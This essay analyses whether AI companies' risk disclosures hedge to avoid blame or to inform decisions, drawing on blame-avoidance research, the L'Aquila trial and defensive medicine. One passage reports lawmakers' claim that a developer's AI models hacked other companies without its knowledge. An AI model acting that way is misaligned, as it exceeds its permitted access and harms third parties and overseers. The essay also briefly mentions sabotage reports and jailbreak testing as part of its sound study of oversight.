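# Do AI risk disclosures hedge to avoid blame rather than to inform decisions?

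## What AI companies disclose about risk, and what a hedge is

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, publish documents about what their models can do and how they might cause harm. Outside organizations test the models and review the companies' arguments, and employees write warnings meant only for colleagues. Much of this writing is cautious. Writers call a danger "low" or "unlikely", report that they found no evidence of it, or add that they can guarantee nothing. This caution may reflect real doubt about a new technology, but it may also protect the writer, who can point to the caveat if something goes wrong. The difference matters to people who use these documents to decide whether to buy, restrict or regulate a model, or to sue over it.

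AI risk disclosure is a recent practice. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a structured statement of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. In 2022 Meta introduced system cards for products in which several models work together. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration compared such documents in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) and found that they varied widely. Meta, for example, gave the percentage of LLaMA's training data that came from each source, but described LLaMA 2's data only as a new mix of public material. Documents that argue about the overall size of a risk came later. Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 and added regular risk reports to its policy in February 2026.

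### Four kinds of document and their readers

A system card is a document that a developer's own staff write and the developer publishes with a model, reporting its capabilities, tests, safeguards and the case for release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves the release decisions that the cards accompany. The cards relate most directly to decisions about release and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that OpenAI had strengthened its protections accordingly. That level is a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back.

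Buyers, researchers and policymakers read system cards too, with more difficulty. A buyer has to work out whether the developer tested the configuration the buyer will run, a problem that The AI Research Center (2026) describes in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*. Comparing companies is also hard because labs often test different things and may use different versions or settings of the same benchmark, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. A card can also change after a purchase. OpenAI (2026) revised the Astra card twice in late September, once to add results on updated alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

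A risk report is a developer's argument about how large the catastrophic risk from its models is. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. Its internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members, receive the report and the internal criticism afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public sees a redacted version.

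Companies also write about risk for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Writing for regulators does not make these documents independent. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the risk reports a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

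An evaluation report, often written by an outside body, presents test results or reviews a developer's claims. The most prominent evaluator publishing such reports is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report, using some non-public material, and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. Evaluators are responsible for their own verdicts, but the company controls much of their access. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. It requires a full outside review only when a report both covers models able to automate AI research and has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks for one. Anthropic names the public and its own employees as the readers,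 but a regulator or a large customer could use the same verdict to demand stronger safeguards.

An internal safety memo is any written warning or risk assessment that circulates inside a company and is not meant for publication. It might be an engineer's message about a failed test or a colleague's critique of a draft risk report. It often needs no approval. Its first readers are managers, who can investigate, delay a release or do nothing. Anthropic also lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy, by name or anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. It updates the board on these reports each quarter.

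A memo can reach readers its writer never had in mind. In August 2026, a group of US lawmakers wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which, by their account, its models had hacked other companies without Anthropic's knowledge. They asked for details, including any potential negligence (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up, also from the Office of Rep. Casar, they complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. If an employee had written such a warning, Congress would now be reading it, and a court might later.

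### Hedges, calibrated and defensive

A hedge is wording that weakens the author's commitment to a claim. "The model probably cannot do this" is a hedged form of "the model cannot do this". Calling something a hedge doesn't imply a motive, and careful scientists hedge often. In Anthropic's sabotage risk report for its model Claude Opus 4.6, the overall assessment, "Very low but not negligible", is a hedge.

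Calibrated uncertainty is stated doubt that matches the evidence. If an author gives probabilities, readers can check them against outcomes. For example, about one in ten of the events the author called 10% likely should happen. A single forecast can hardly pass or fail this test, because events that a good forecaster calls unlikely still happen sometimes.

Doubt expressed in words is harder to score than a probability, but it can still visibly follow the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached one of its capability thresholds, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level AI researcher. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company thus told readers that its evidence was weak and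 its doubt was growing. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had already committed to writing a report on sabotage, meaning deliberate undermining by the model, for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Because Anthropic gave no probability, nobody can prove that its doubt was the right size, and the most we can say is that it is a good candidate for calibrated uncertainty.

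A defensive hedge lowers the author's expected blame without telling the reader how likely or how bad the harm is. Anthropic's scaling policy has an example in its discussion of the safeguards meant to stop people with basic technical training from using the company's models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard for these safeguards, but "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". If somebody defeats the safeguards, the company can say it made no guarantee. A reader can't tell from the clause whether the chance of that happening is 1% or 50%.

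The definition depends on that effect, not on the author's intent, so a hedge can be defensive even if it is accurate and wasn't written to avoid blame. The sentence is true, and a company that guaranteed its safeguards against every future attacker would be misleading people. Some caution is also normal in a policy, because a policy is a list of commitments, and Anthropic uses its risk reports to estimate risk.

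### When a statement can change a decision

A statement is decision-relevant if it is able to change what a reader with a choice to make should do. Some simple arithmetic makes this exact. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100 (the units could be dollars, lives or weeks of delay, provided both figures use the same ones). Without the precaution, the reader's expected loss is the probability of harm, *p*, multiplied by 100. The precaution is worth buying when that product exceeds 10:

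*p* × 100 > 10, so *p* > 10%.

This 10% is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost. It equals the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. A less effective precaution has a higher threshold. If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold is 10 divided by 50, or 20%.

This reader might see one of three warnings. If the warning is "2%", the expected loss is 2, which is less than the precaution costs, so the reader should skip it. If it is "40%", the expected loss is 40, and the reader should buy the precaution. "Cannot be ruled out" is compatible with both figures, and with one in a million, so it doesn't help the reader choose. The reader can ignore the phrase, look for an estimate elsewhere, or buy every precaution on offer, since hardly any harm can be ruled out entirely.

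A warning can be useful without being precise. For a reader who would act on a risk of 10% or more, "somewhere between 1% and 5%" is heavily hedged but settles the matter, because the whole range is below 10%. "Somewhere between 5% and 20%" leaves the choice open but tells the reader that better tests might be worth paying for. The author can't make this comparison in advance for every reader, because thresholds differ. A regulator weighing a precaution that costs 10 against a loss of 10,000 has an action threshold of 0.1%, so an estimate of 2% is an urgent warning for that regulator, though it is below the first reader's threshold. A developer who writes only that a risk is acceptable has applied the developer's own threshold without giving other readers the estimate they need to apply theirs.

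When the possible loss is a catastrophe, the threshold for acting may be so low that knowing an ability "cannot be ruled out" seems enough to justify acting. I think this defense of the phrase is half right, because a developer can make the phrase useful by committing beforehand to add specific safeguards if it cannot rule out a particular ability.

Anthropic's promise of sabotage reports worked roughly this way. Without such a rule, the phrase supports every precaution against every conceivable catastrophe equally, so it doesn't help a reader with a limited budget rank them.

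### Five questions for a risk statement

Five questions bring out how much a reader can do with a given statement.

1. *What event is claimed?* An ability, an attack and a catastrophe are different events, and the same word can cover different ones. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company notes that its older, internal framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the legal one.
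2. *How likely is it?* The answer may be a number, a range or a word. The claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August run from "very unlikely" through "unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely", which gives readers an order but not the distances between the steps.
3. *On what evidence?* In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way of talking the model past its safeguards. How much that is worth depends on how hard people looked.
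4. *What action follows?* In the same card Anthropic reports choosing a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks. Outsiders can ask later whether the margin was there and when it ended.
5. *What observation would show the statement wrong?* Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models contribute to catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". A quiet decade would not contradict that, and neither would a disaster. Compare Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research, which it will treat as met if, among other things, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. That is a demanding test, but people could find out that a model had passed it.

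A statement can do badly on all five and still be sincere. Its author may know very little.

### Why motive is hard to observe

Several different reasons can produce the same hedged sentence, and the evidence of which one applied is in drafts, meetings and private conversations. In 2024, NTIA officials found it difficult to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns", because a gap in a document might reflect an executive's decision or a fact about the system. Anthropic lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redaction, and commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. Public safety is a serious reason, since a precise account of how a model helps someone build a weapon could itself help someone build one. Experts who disagree may also choose a vague word because it is the only one they can all accept.

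Fear of blame is one possible reason companies hedge, because readers do use disclosures against the companies that make them. The lawmakers who asked Anthropic about negligence relied partly on Anthropic's own disclosures. This shows that a company has reason to fear being candid, but not that fear shaped any particular sentence.

Outsiders can look for patterns in how companies word their hedges, when they add them, and what they do about the doubts they express. A company that hedges because it is unsure should hedge more where its evidence is thin and drop the caveat once tests settle the matter, while a company that hedges to avoid blame has reason to keep the caveat whatever the tests find. If blame drives the wording, hedges should also multiply when lawsuits or hearings become more likely, even though the evidence about the model hasn't changed. Real doubt about a serious harm should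 lead to another test, a delay, or a stronger safeguard, so it is suspicious when the same doubt appears in document after document and nobody acts on it.

Each of these signs can mislead. A company may repeat a stock phrase because it is still uncertain. Lawsuits tend to follow real dangers, so hedging can increase with danger for reasons other than fear of blame. A company can also use the same paragraph to strengthen its safeguards and to protect itself. An inference about motive is therefore stronger when wording, incentives and consequences all support it, and when researchers can compare people who faced a threat of blame with similar people who did not.

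## How fear of blame changes what a warner writes

Political scientists trace much of officials' caution to blame avoidance, which means choosing words, structures or policies to reduce the blame one will bear if things go wrong. Most of their evidence comes from politicians, regulators and intelligence analysts, so it may not apply fully to AI companies. But like them, people who write AI risk reports describe uncertain dangers to readers who will judge them later, knowing how things turned out.

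### Why blame weighs more than credit

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and care less about getting credit for popular ones. This is because voters have a negativity bias, meaning they respond more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. Suppose a policy takes $100 from each of a thousand voters and gives it to a thousand others. If the losers remember this at the next election and most of the winners don't, the politician loses votes even though the gains equal the losses. Politicians who mainly want to avoid blame behave differently from those who care mainly about good policy. Weaver's list of their defensive strategies includes keeping awkward issues off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck and jumping on the bandwagon.

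Someone who writes warnings can be blamed for a miss, when harm comes without a warning, or for a false alarm, when no harm follows a warning. People tend to be angrier about misses. Just after Hurricane Irene in 2011, the psychologist Peter McGraw said in an NPR report carried by WYSO that people may grumble about an exaggerated warning, but they don't become outraged as they would if an official had told them it was safe to stay and the storm then destroyed their house.

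Blame doesn't match probability well either. In the same report, Howard Kunreuther, who studies risk management, described experiments run after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Participants thought terrorists were more likely to use a truck bomb than a hijacked airliner, yet they were much more willing to blame the government for failing to stop the hijacking. Hindsight also makes past events look far more predictable than they were. If an author puts a risk at 5% and the harm then happens, readers may find it hard to believe that anyone could have thought the risk was so low.

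People who fear blame can misjudge what attracts it. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mostly because people thought better of their leadership. This limits Weaver's theory but does not refute it, since politicians may dodge blame even when doing so hurts them. The finding also may not apply to people who could owe damages as well as lose votes. *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* (Hood, 2002) notes that insurers often discourage the public authorities they cover from disclosing anything that might look like an admission of fault. A company's lawyers have the same reason to object to frank statements about risk.

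### Changing the words, the organization or the policy

Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, extended the theory from politicians to whole organizations. His book *The Blame Game* sorts defenses against blame into three groups. Presentational strategies change how people see an event, through spin, excuses or a low profile. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, for example by handing a decision to a contractor or a panel of experts. Policy strategies change what the organization does, through strict protocols or by giving up an activity that might go wrong. An AI company could use all three for a single danger by adding a caveat to a system card, hiring an outside reviewer and following a checklist, though a company that cared only about safety might do the same.

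Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, looked for these defenses in six areas of British risk regulation, from radon in homes to dangerous dogs. They found that three of the areas had come under growing pressure to be more open, and that organizations in those three seldom just complied. Some stalled or denied the problem, and some reorganized so that it was harder to say who was responsible. Others wrote protocols or withdrew a service.

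The clearest example involving risk wording is the assessment of people released from prison after sexual offenses against children. A 1997 law required police to record these offenders' names and addresses, which made it easier to blame officials if an offender committed another offense. Police and probation officers began sharing decisions with other agencies so that no single agency would carry the blame. They also adopted written checklists, which many interviewees recognized as a defense in case something went wrong. Because officers leaned toward caution when assessing individuals, they classed many as "high risk". The label protected the officials who applied it, but as it covered more people, it became less useful for showing housing officials which offenders needed the closest attention. As a result, some local authorities took on heavier burdens, and a few refused to house such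 offenders.

Hood and Rothstein also describe "prebuttal", defined as "the manufacture of excuses or alibis in advance". Many defensive hedges fit that description. *Blame Avoidance in Government Communication* (Hansson, 2016) similarly distinguishes reactive blame avoidance, which follows an accusation, from anticipative blame avoidance. Hansson examined text, talk and images that the British government produced after the financial crisis of the late 2000s, along with guidelines for its communications staff. The defensive techniques included denial, framing and choices about how to represent the people involved. "Mistakes happened", for instance, leaves out whoever made them. The study is exploratory and concerns public relations more than risk assessment, so it is more useful for recognizing defensive language than for estimating how common it is.

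Rules that force disclosure don't necessarily solve this. Hood (2007) says in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?* that blame avoidance can leave a transparency rule with no effect, a side effect or the opposite of the intended effect. British pesticide reporting came close to having no effect. In 1999 the government decided to name the retailers and suppliers of the food it tested, but it published the results annually and gave suppliers at least eight weeks' notice, so they could reply that they had fixed the problem long ago.

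In Northern Ireland, fear of blame may instead have led officials to keep fewer records. A renewable heating scheme there paid businesses more in subsidies than they spent on fuel, at an estimated cost of £700 million over 20 years. Worthy reports in *Light and Shadows* that the head of the civil service told an inquiry that officials had stopped recording all their meetings, partly because it was sometimes "safer" to have no record that a freedom-of-information request could reveal. The politician Arlene Foster denied that this happened. Worthy adds that earlier research on freedom of information in the UK found officials generally more afraid of lacking a record than of having one, so the Northern Irish practice may not be typical.

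Organizations can also become more open when someone else bears the expense. After the government privatized water supply in England and Wales in 1989, the new companies had to test for pesticides and publish the results. They could pass the full cost of compliance on to customers, who could not switch suppliers. The companies spent about £2 billion, and the system became substantially open. Hood and Rothstein conclude that an organization's response to openness depends heavily on how much blame and liability it expects openness to bring.

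They call their conclusions tentative because they had only three cases of strong pressure. Reviewers have also doubted the wider evidence. Page and McLean (2025), in *Christopher Hood*, quote one who said that Hood's anecdotes "make for great story telling, but are they convincing data?" The complaint is fair, because the cases show that officials use these defenses and sometimes admit why, but not how much of an organization's caution comes from fear of blame.

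### Analysts whom critics blame for both kinds of error

An author who feared blame only for missed threats would warn about everything, but critics also blame intelligence analysts for false alarms. They accused American agencies of failing to piece together the evidence before the September 11 attacks, then of reading too much into the evidence on Iraq after investigators found no weapons of mass destruction there. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers called this "accountability ping-pong".

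They explain it with signal detection theory, the standard way of separating an observer's skill from the observer's willingness to raise an alarm. An analyst sorting authoritarian regimes into stable and unstable ones, for example, will find some evidence that points clearly one way and much that fits both. When the evidence fits both, the analyst will make errors under any amount of pressure and can choose only which kind. Criticism changes how much evidence the analyst requires before warning, but doesn't improve the analyst's ability to tell the regimes apart. After missing a collapse, the analyst warns on weaker evidence, catching more collapses but raising more false alarms. When critics complain about the false alarms, the analyst demands stronger evidence, and another miss becomes more likely.

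One way for a warner to avoid blame is to make only claims that no one can hold against them. Tetlock and Mellers argue that agencies that fear blame have reason to write estimates that are as informative as they can honestly manage but also as "qualification-laden, open-ended, and nonfalsifiable" as they can get away with. They invent an estimate about a change of leader in North Korea, in which the regime will "quite likely" go on making threats, but the succession brings uncertainty and the possibility of a sharp turn toward either confrontation or conciliation. Whoever wrote it could claim foresight after an attack, an economic opening, a coup or no change.

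The agencies also say they avoid numbers because numbers would imply more rigor than they intend, because analysts' judgments are uncertain, and because probabilities don't apply to unique events. Tetlock and Mellers reject the first two reasons. A reader can't tell whether "quite possible" means one in ten or seven in ten, and an author who means a range that wide can state it. They take the third reason more seriously, since an analyst of the Soviet collapse had no earlier Soviet collapses to consult, and a single outcome can't refute a forecast of 10% or 90%. They answer that checking numerical forecasts against many outcomes shows how imprecise the forecasters' knowledge is.

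AI developers have some grounds for giving the third reason, since nobody has a table of past AI catastrophes either. Tetlock and Mellers find it "hard not to view" the refusal to use numbers as obfuscation, partly because intelligence professionals have known for decades that the words used instead are ambiguous. But their argument infers the motive from the incentive and the weakness of the official reasons. They did not compare estimates that analysts wrote under heavy and light threats of blame.

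### The L'Aquila earthquake trial

In Italy, this kind of blame once led to prison sentences. On April 6, 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila and displaced 65,000 more, according to ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014). *The L'Aquila sentences* (Bettini, 2015) recounts that the region is highly seismically active and that a sequence of tremors had begun there that January. A technician at a nearby physics institute had also been predicting major earthquakes that didn't come, according to *Italian court acquits seismologists convicted of manslaughter* (2014). The government's Civil Protection Department convened a panel of experts, who met a few days before the disaster and had to discuss a real but unpredictable hazard in a town that had already heard false alarms.

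In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and one official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The court found that the seven had negligently downplayed the risk of an earthquake, according to *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (Mackinnon, 2014). The Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter* likewise describes the offense as making falsely reassuring statements. Scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict an earthquake, but experts who can't predict one can still avoid telling people that they are safe.

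On November 10, 2014, three appeal judges overturned the scientists' manslaughter convictions. The presiding judge said there was "no case to answer", according to JURIST's *Italy court overturns manslaughter convictions of six scientists* (2014). *L'Aquila earthquake scientists win appeal* reports that the judges upheld De Bernardinis's conviction on a related charge, with a two-year sentence. Italian law does not enforce such sentences before an appeal, so the acquittal spared the scientists prison, but they had already lived with the convictions for two years. An adviser elsewhere in Italy could reasonably fear being tried, even if they expected to win on appeal.

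After this, a frightened adviser could safely write "A strong earthquake cannot be ruled out", because in L'Aquila that was true every day. No prosecutor could call it reassuring, and if the tremors faded, nobody could call it a failed prediction. But the warning omits whether the tremors had raised the chance of a strong earthquake that week and by roughly how much, say from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, which a family would need to know to decide whether to sleep outdoors.

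According to JURIST, geologists warned that the risk of prosecution for wrong predictions could deter experts from helping governments prepare for earthquakes at all. That would be an extreme form of the policy strategies Hood describes. These reports show the threat of prosecution and the fear it caused, but not that Italian experts changed their wording afterward. The first court's concern also deserves some weight, because someone wrongly reassured by an official may be worse off than someone who heard nothing.

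### A model of the author's choice

Simple arithmetic shows why a hedge is so attractive. Suppose an author can stay silent, give a clear warning or write a hedge such as "harm cannot be ruled out". Afterward the harm either happens or doesn't, and the author receives some amount of blame. These amounts are invented:

| Author's choice | Blame if harm follows | Blame if no harm follows |
|---|---:|---:|
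| Silence | 100 | 0 |
| Clear warning | 0 | 20 |
| Hedge | 10 | 1 |

They follow the pattern described above. A miss costs more than a false alarm, and the hedge costs little either way. If the author thinks harm has probability *p*, the expected blame for each choice is:

- silence: 100*p*
- clear warning: 20(1 − *p*)
- hedge: 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*

Take away the hedge for a moment. The author should warn when warning brings less expected blame than silence:

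20(1 − *p*) < 100*p*, so 20 < 120*p*, and *p* > 1/6, or about 16.7%.

In the earlier example, where a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, the reader would want to act on any risk above 10%, but the author stays silent about risks between 10% and 16.7%. The author's silence and warnings are still informative, because a warning always means the risk is above 16.7%.

Now allow the hedge. It beats silence when

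1 + 9*p* < 100*p*, so *p* > 1/91, or about 1.1%.

It beats a clear warning when

1 + 9*p* < 20 − 20*p*, so 29*p* < 19, and *p* < 19/29, or about 65.5%.

The hedge therefore gives the author the least expected blame for every risk between 1.1% and 65.5%. At a risk of 2%, the author can expect blame of 2 for silence, 19.6 for a warning and 1.18 for the hedge. At 40%, the figures are 40, 12 and 4.6. The author writes the same sentence in both cases, although the first risk is well below the reader's threshold and the second is far above it.

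Suppose a reader faces ten separate dangers with probabilities of 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 8%, 12%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 80%. A reader who knows only the average, about 27%, should buy all ten precautions, for a total cost of 100. If the author can hedge, they stay silent about the 0.5% danger, clearly warn about the 80% danger and hedge on the other eight. The average risk among those eight is about 23%, so the reader should still buy all eight precautions, the same decision as without the hedge.

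Skipping the one danger the author didn't mention lowers the reader's expected total loss from 100 to 90.5. The total would be 77.5 if the author could only warn or stay silent, and 75.5 if the author gave the probabilities. So in this example, limiting the author to warning or silence preserves almost all the value of good information, while allowing hedges removes most of it. Even a perfect understanding of the author's incentives wouldn't help the reader, because knowing why someone wrote the hedge doesn't reveal which of the eight dangers it refers to.

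The model leaves out a great deal, including real authors' consciences and professional pride. It assumes that the author knows the probability and cares only about blame. Different weights would move every boundary. The result depends mainly on the assumption that a hedge draws little blame in both columns, which is the one to check against real documents.

### What the theory predicts, and what else could explain the wording

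If fear of blame drives the wording, the same words should appear at very different levels of risk, as the model's hedge does between 1.1% and 65.5%. The British "high risk" label was used in a similar way. Numbers should be scarcest where liability is greatest, because an injured person's lawyer can compare a published probability with what the company then did. A defensive author would give exact scores for an AI model's skill at mathematics but describe its role in a death vaguely. The wording should also change after lawsuits and hearings, not only after new evidence.

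Innocent explanations can produce some of the same patterns, but they differ in the details.

| Explanation | Where the wording is vague | Where numbers are missing | When the wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | Across risks of very different sizes | Where harm could bring a lawsuit or inquiry | After legal or political events |
| Immature science | Where tests are few or experts disagree | Where nobody can yet measure the risk | After new tests or incidents |
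| Trade secrets | Around methods, data and costs | Where a figure would help a competitor | Once competitors know the secret |
| Information too dangerous to publish | Around ways of causing harm | Where a figure would guide an attacker | Once safeguards improve or the facts are public |
| Haste | Anywhere, often in text copied from an earlier document | Where staff ran out of time | In later corrections |

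Immature science is the most serious alternative to fear of blame as an explanation for hedging in AI risk disclosures. It explains wide ranges better than missing ones, because a team that knows very little can still write "between 1% and 50%". Some scientists will object that even this range would be made up, and they may be right when the danger has no precedent.

Trade secrecy explains why a company leaves out details of how it built or tested something. It's a less convincing reason to withhold the overall estimate of a danger, which would seldom help a rival build anything. Companies can also use secrecy selectively. Hood and Rothstein found that British food and agricultural companies wanted openness about how officials set safety standards, but cited commercial confidentiality when openness would have exposed breaches of those standards.

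Publication can be dangerous. British police kept their register of offenders largely private. Civil liberties groups had warned that publicity would encourage vigilantes and drive offenders into hiding, where nobody could supervise them, but the police also had their own reasons to prefer privacy. An AI company that withholds details of a biological weapons test might likewise be protecting both the public and itself. It could usually publish its estimate of the risk without the method, though, so a missing estimate needs a further explanation.

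A rushed author may contradict an earlier page or forget to update a figure, but should do so about as often in sections that carry no legal risk as in those that do. If the errors and gaps are concentrated in sections on the harms most likely to lead to lawsuits, haste alone is a poor explanation.

Checking whether a company has an estimate would help distinguish several of these explanations. If its staff have written "about 15%" in a private document while the public version calls the risk "low", immature science and haste can hardly explain the difference. Secrecy, public safety and fear of blame remain possible. If the company also withholds the figure from a regulator who would keep it confidential, secrecy and public safety become less likely, because a company worried only about competitors or attackers would have little reason to do so. Outsiders seldom get to compare private and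 public versions. They can more easily compare how one document describes two dangers that are about equally hard to measure but carry different legal exposure.

### Blame can also improve a warning

Fear of blame can also be useful, although the theory so far presents it as a source of distortion. If every weight in the model is zero, the author is penalized neither for silence about a 60% risk nor for a clear warning, and so has no reason to write anything. Only blame for silence makes this author speak, and real authors who are tired, busy or fond of their product may sometimes need the same incentive. At L'Aquila, the fear of having to justify a reassuring statement could have led an expert to check the evidence for it first.

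In *The Blame Game*, Hood makes a version of this objection to the usual complaints about blame, arguing that blaming can help establish who is responsible for what and that avoiding blame has good forms as well as bad ones. In a lecture on the same theme, Hood said we should discourage only "the wrong sort of blame-avoidance". The British police shared their files partly to spread the blame, but agencies that had rarely exchanged information about released offenders began to do so. A central government handed responsibility for air pollution to local authorities, perhaps so that someone else would take the blame, but those authorities still had to assess their air against published measurements of benzene, which causes cancer.

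Boerbaitz, reviewing Hood's book, draws out the implication that a reform may both deflect blame and improve performance, so asking which it aims to do can be a false choice. The same is true of AI disclosures. A company that runs another evaluation because it fears a lawsuit still learns something about its model, and so do its readers if it publishes the result. Hood's defense of blame avoidance is much weaker for a bare caveat, because an author can add "cannot be ruled out" without finding out anything, whereas the police had to exchange files and the local authorities had to study their air before they could use that work as protection.

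## What medicine shows about decisions and reports made under threat of a lawsuit

Research on officials and intelligence analysts rarely compares people who face a heavy threat of blame with similar people who face a light one. Medical researchers can make that comparison because US states changed their malpractice laws at different times and because one large group of American patients can't sue their doctors. Most of these studies measure what doctors do, and only a few look at what they write. Still, they give a rough estimate of how large an effect a legal threat has, which Hood's case studies could not.

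### Two forms of defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is any test, treatment or refusal of care that a doctor chooses mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, distinguish "positive" defensive medicine, which is care the patient doesn't need, from "negative" defensive medicine, which is the avoidance of risky procedures. For example, a doctor might order a brain scan for a patient who almost certainly has a simple headache, or an obstetrician might stop accepting complicated pregnancies.

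Malpractice law encourages doctors to imitate each other. A patient who sues must show, among other things, that the doctor fell short of professional standards, which courts usually base on customary practice. Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014) write in *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* that doctors therefore feel compelled to provide as much care as they believe their peers provide. Once most doctors scan every patient with a headache, skipping the scan becomes legally risky, even if the scans seldom find anything.

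Few of these decisions have a purely legal motive. A scan may also reassure the patient, settle the doctor's own doubts and bring the hospital money. Definitions of defensive medicine differ on whether such cases count. *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice*, from the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), includes care that doctors choose primarily for legal reasons. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* (Jena, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2015) includes only care whose sole purpose is to reduce liability.

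### What doctors say they do

The best-known survey took place in Pennsylvania in 2003, soon after several insurers left the state and malpractice premiums rose sharply. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 physicians in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including general surgery, obstetrics and radiology. About nine in ten said they practiced defensive medicine, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005). Fox News puts the figure at 93% and reports that 92% ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals.

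Surveys elsewhere have had similar results. Jena and colleagues cite one in which 78% of British hospital doctors reported defensive practice, and another in which Massachusetts physicians attributed 20% to 30% of imaging and 13% of hospital admissions to it. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, cites a meta-analysis estimating that about three-quarters of doctors worldwide practice defensively. The defensive practices that the Turkish doctors reported included keeping fuller records and putting more emphasis on informed consent.

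### What happens when the legal threat changes

If doctors practice defensive medicine, as they say they do, they should provide less care when lawsuits become harder to win. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) tested this with patient records from 1984, 1987 and 1990. The records covered nearly all elderly patients whom hospitals treated for serious heart disease under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. Some states limited malpractice liability during those years and others didn't, so the researchers could compare trends in the two groups.

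Hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% in states that limited liability directly, for example by capping damages, relative to states that did not. Deaths and serious complications hardly changed. *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler 1999), a later account of the work, puts the cost of the extra treatment at more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived the year. The effect was smaller for heart attacks than for ischemic heart disease, a less severe illness in which it is often less clear that a patient needs intensive treatment. Fear of a lawsuit apparently influenced doctors more when they had more choice about treatment.

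The finding may not extend far beyond heart disease. The Congressional Budget Office looked for similar effects in other illnesses and didn't find them. States that reform their laws may also differ from other states in ways that researchers can't fully measure.

Frakes and Gruber found a cleaner comparison in the US military. Active-duty patients can't sue over negligent treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue if a civilian hospital treats them. Their families can sue in either place. As an invented example, suppose care off base costs $100 for everyone, while care on base costs $88 for a service member and $93 for a family member. Treatment on base saves $12 for the service member and $7 for the family member, so immunity from lawsuits could explain the $5 difference. The researchers also used a series of base hospital closures, which pushed many service members into civilian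 hospitals, where they could sue.

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes data on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Spending on inpatient care for service members was about 5% lower when they couldn't sue, and diagnostic testing was 22% lower. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients from the lower spending, but they call their evidence "suggestive". The results may not apply to civilian hospitals, because service members are healthier than most patients and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, which gives them less reason to order tests for the income. The 5% is also the effect of removing malpractice suits altogether, which goes further than any of the state reforms.

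Legal immunity didn't reduce every kind of care. In a 2020 study summarized by Courtemanche and Garuccio, Frakes and Gruber found more caesarean deliveries in the same military system when patients couldn't sue. One possible reason is that an operation can lead to a lawsuit, so fear of being sued may make some doctors operate less.

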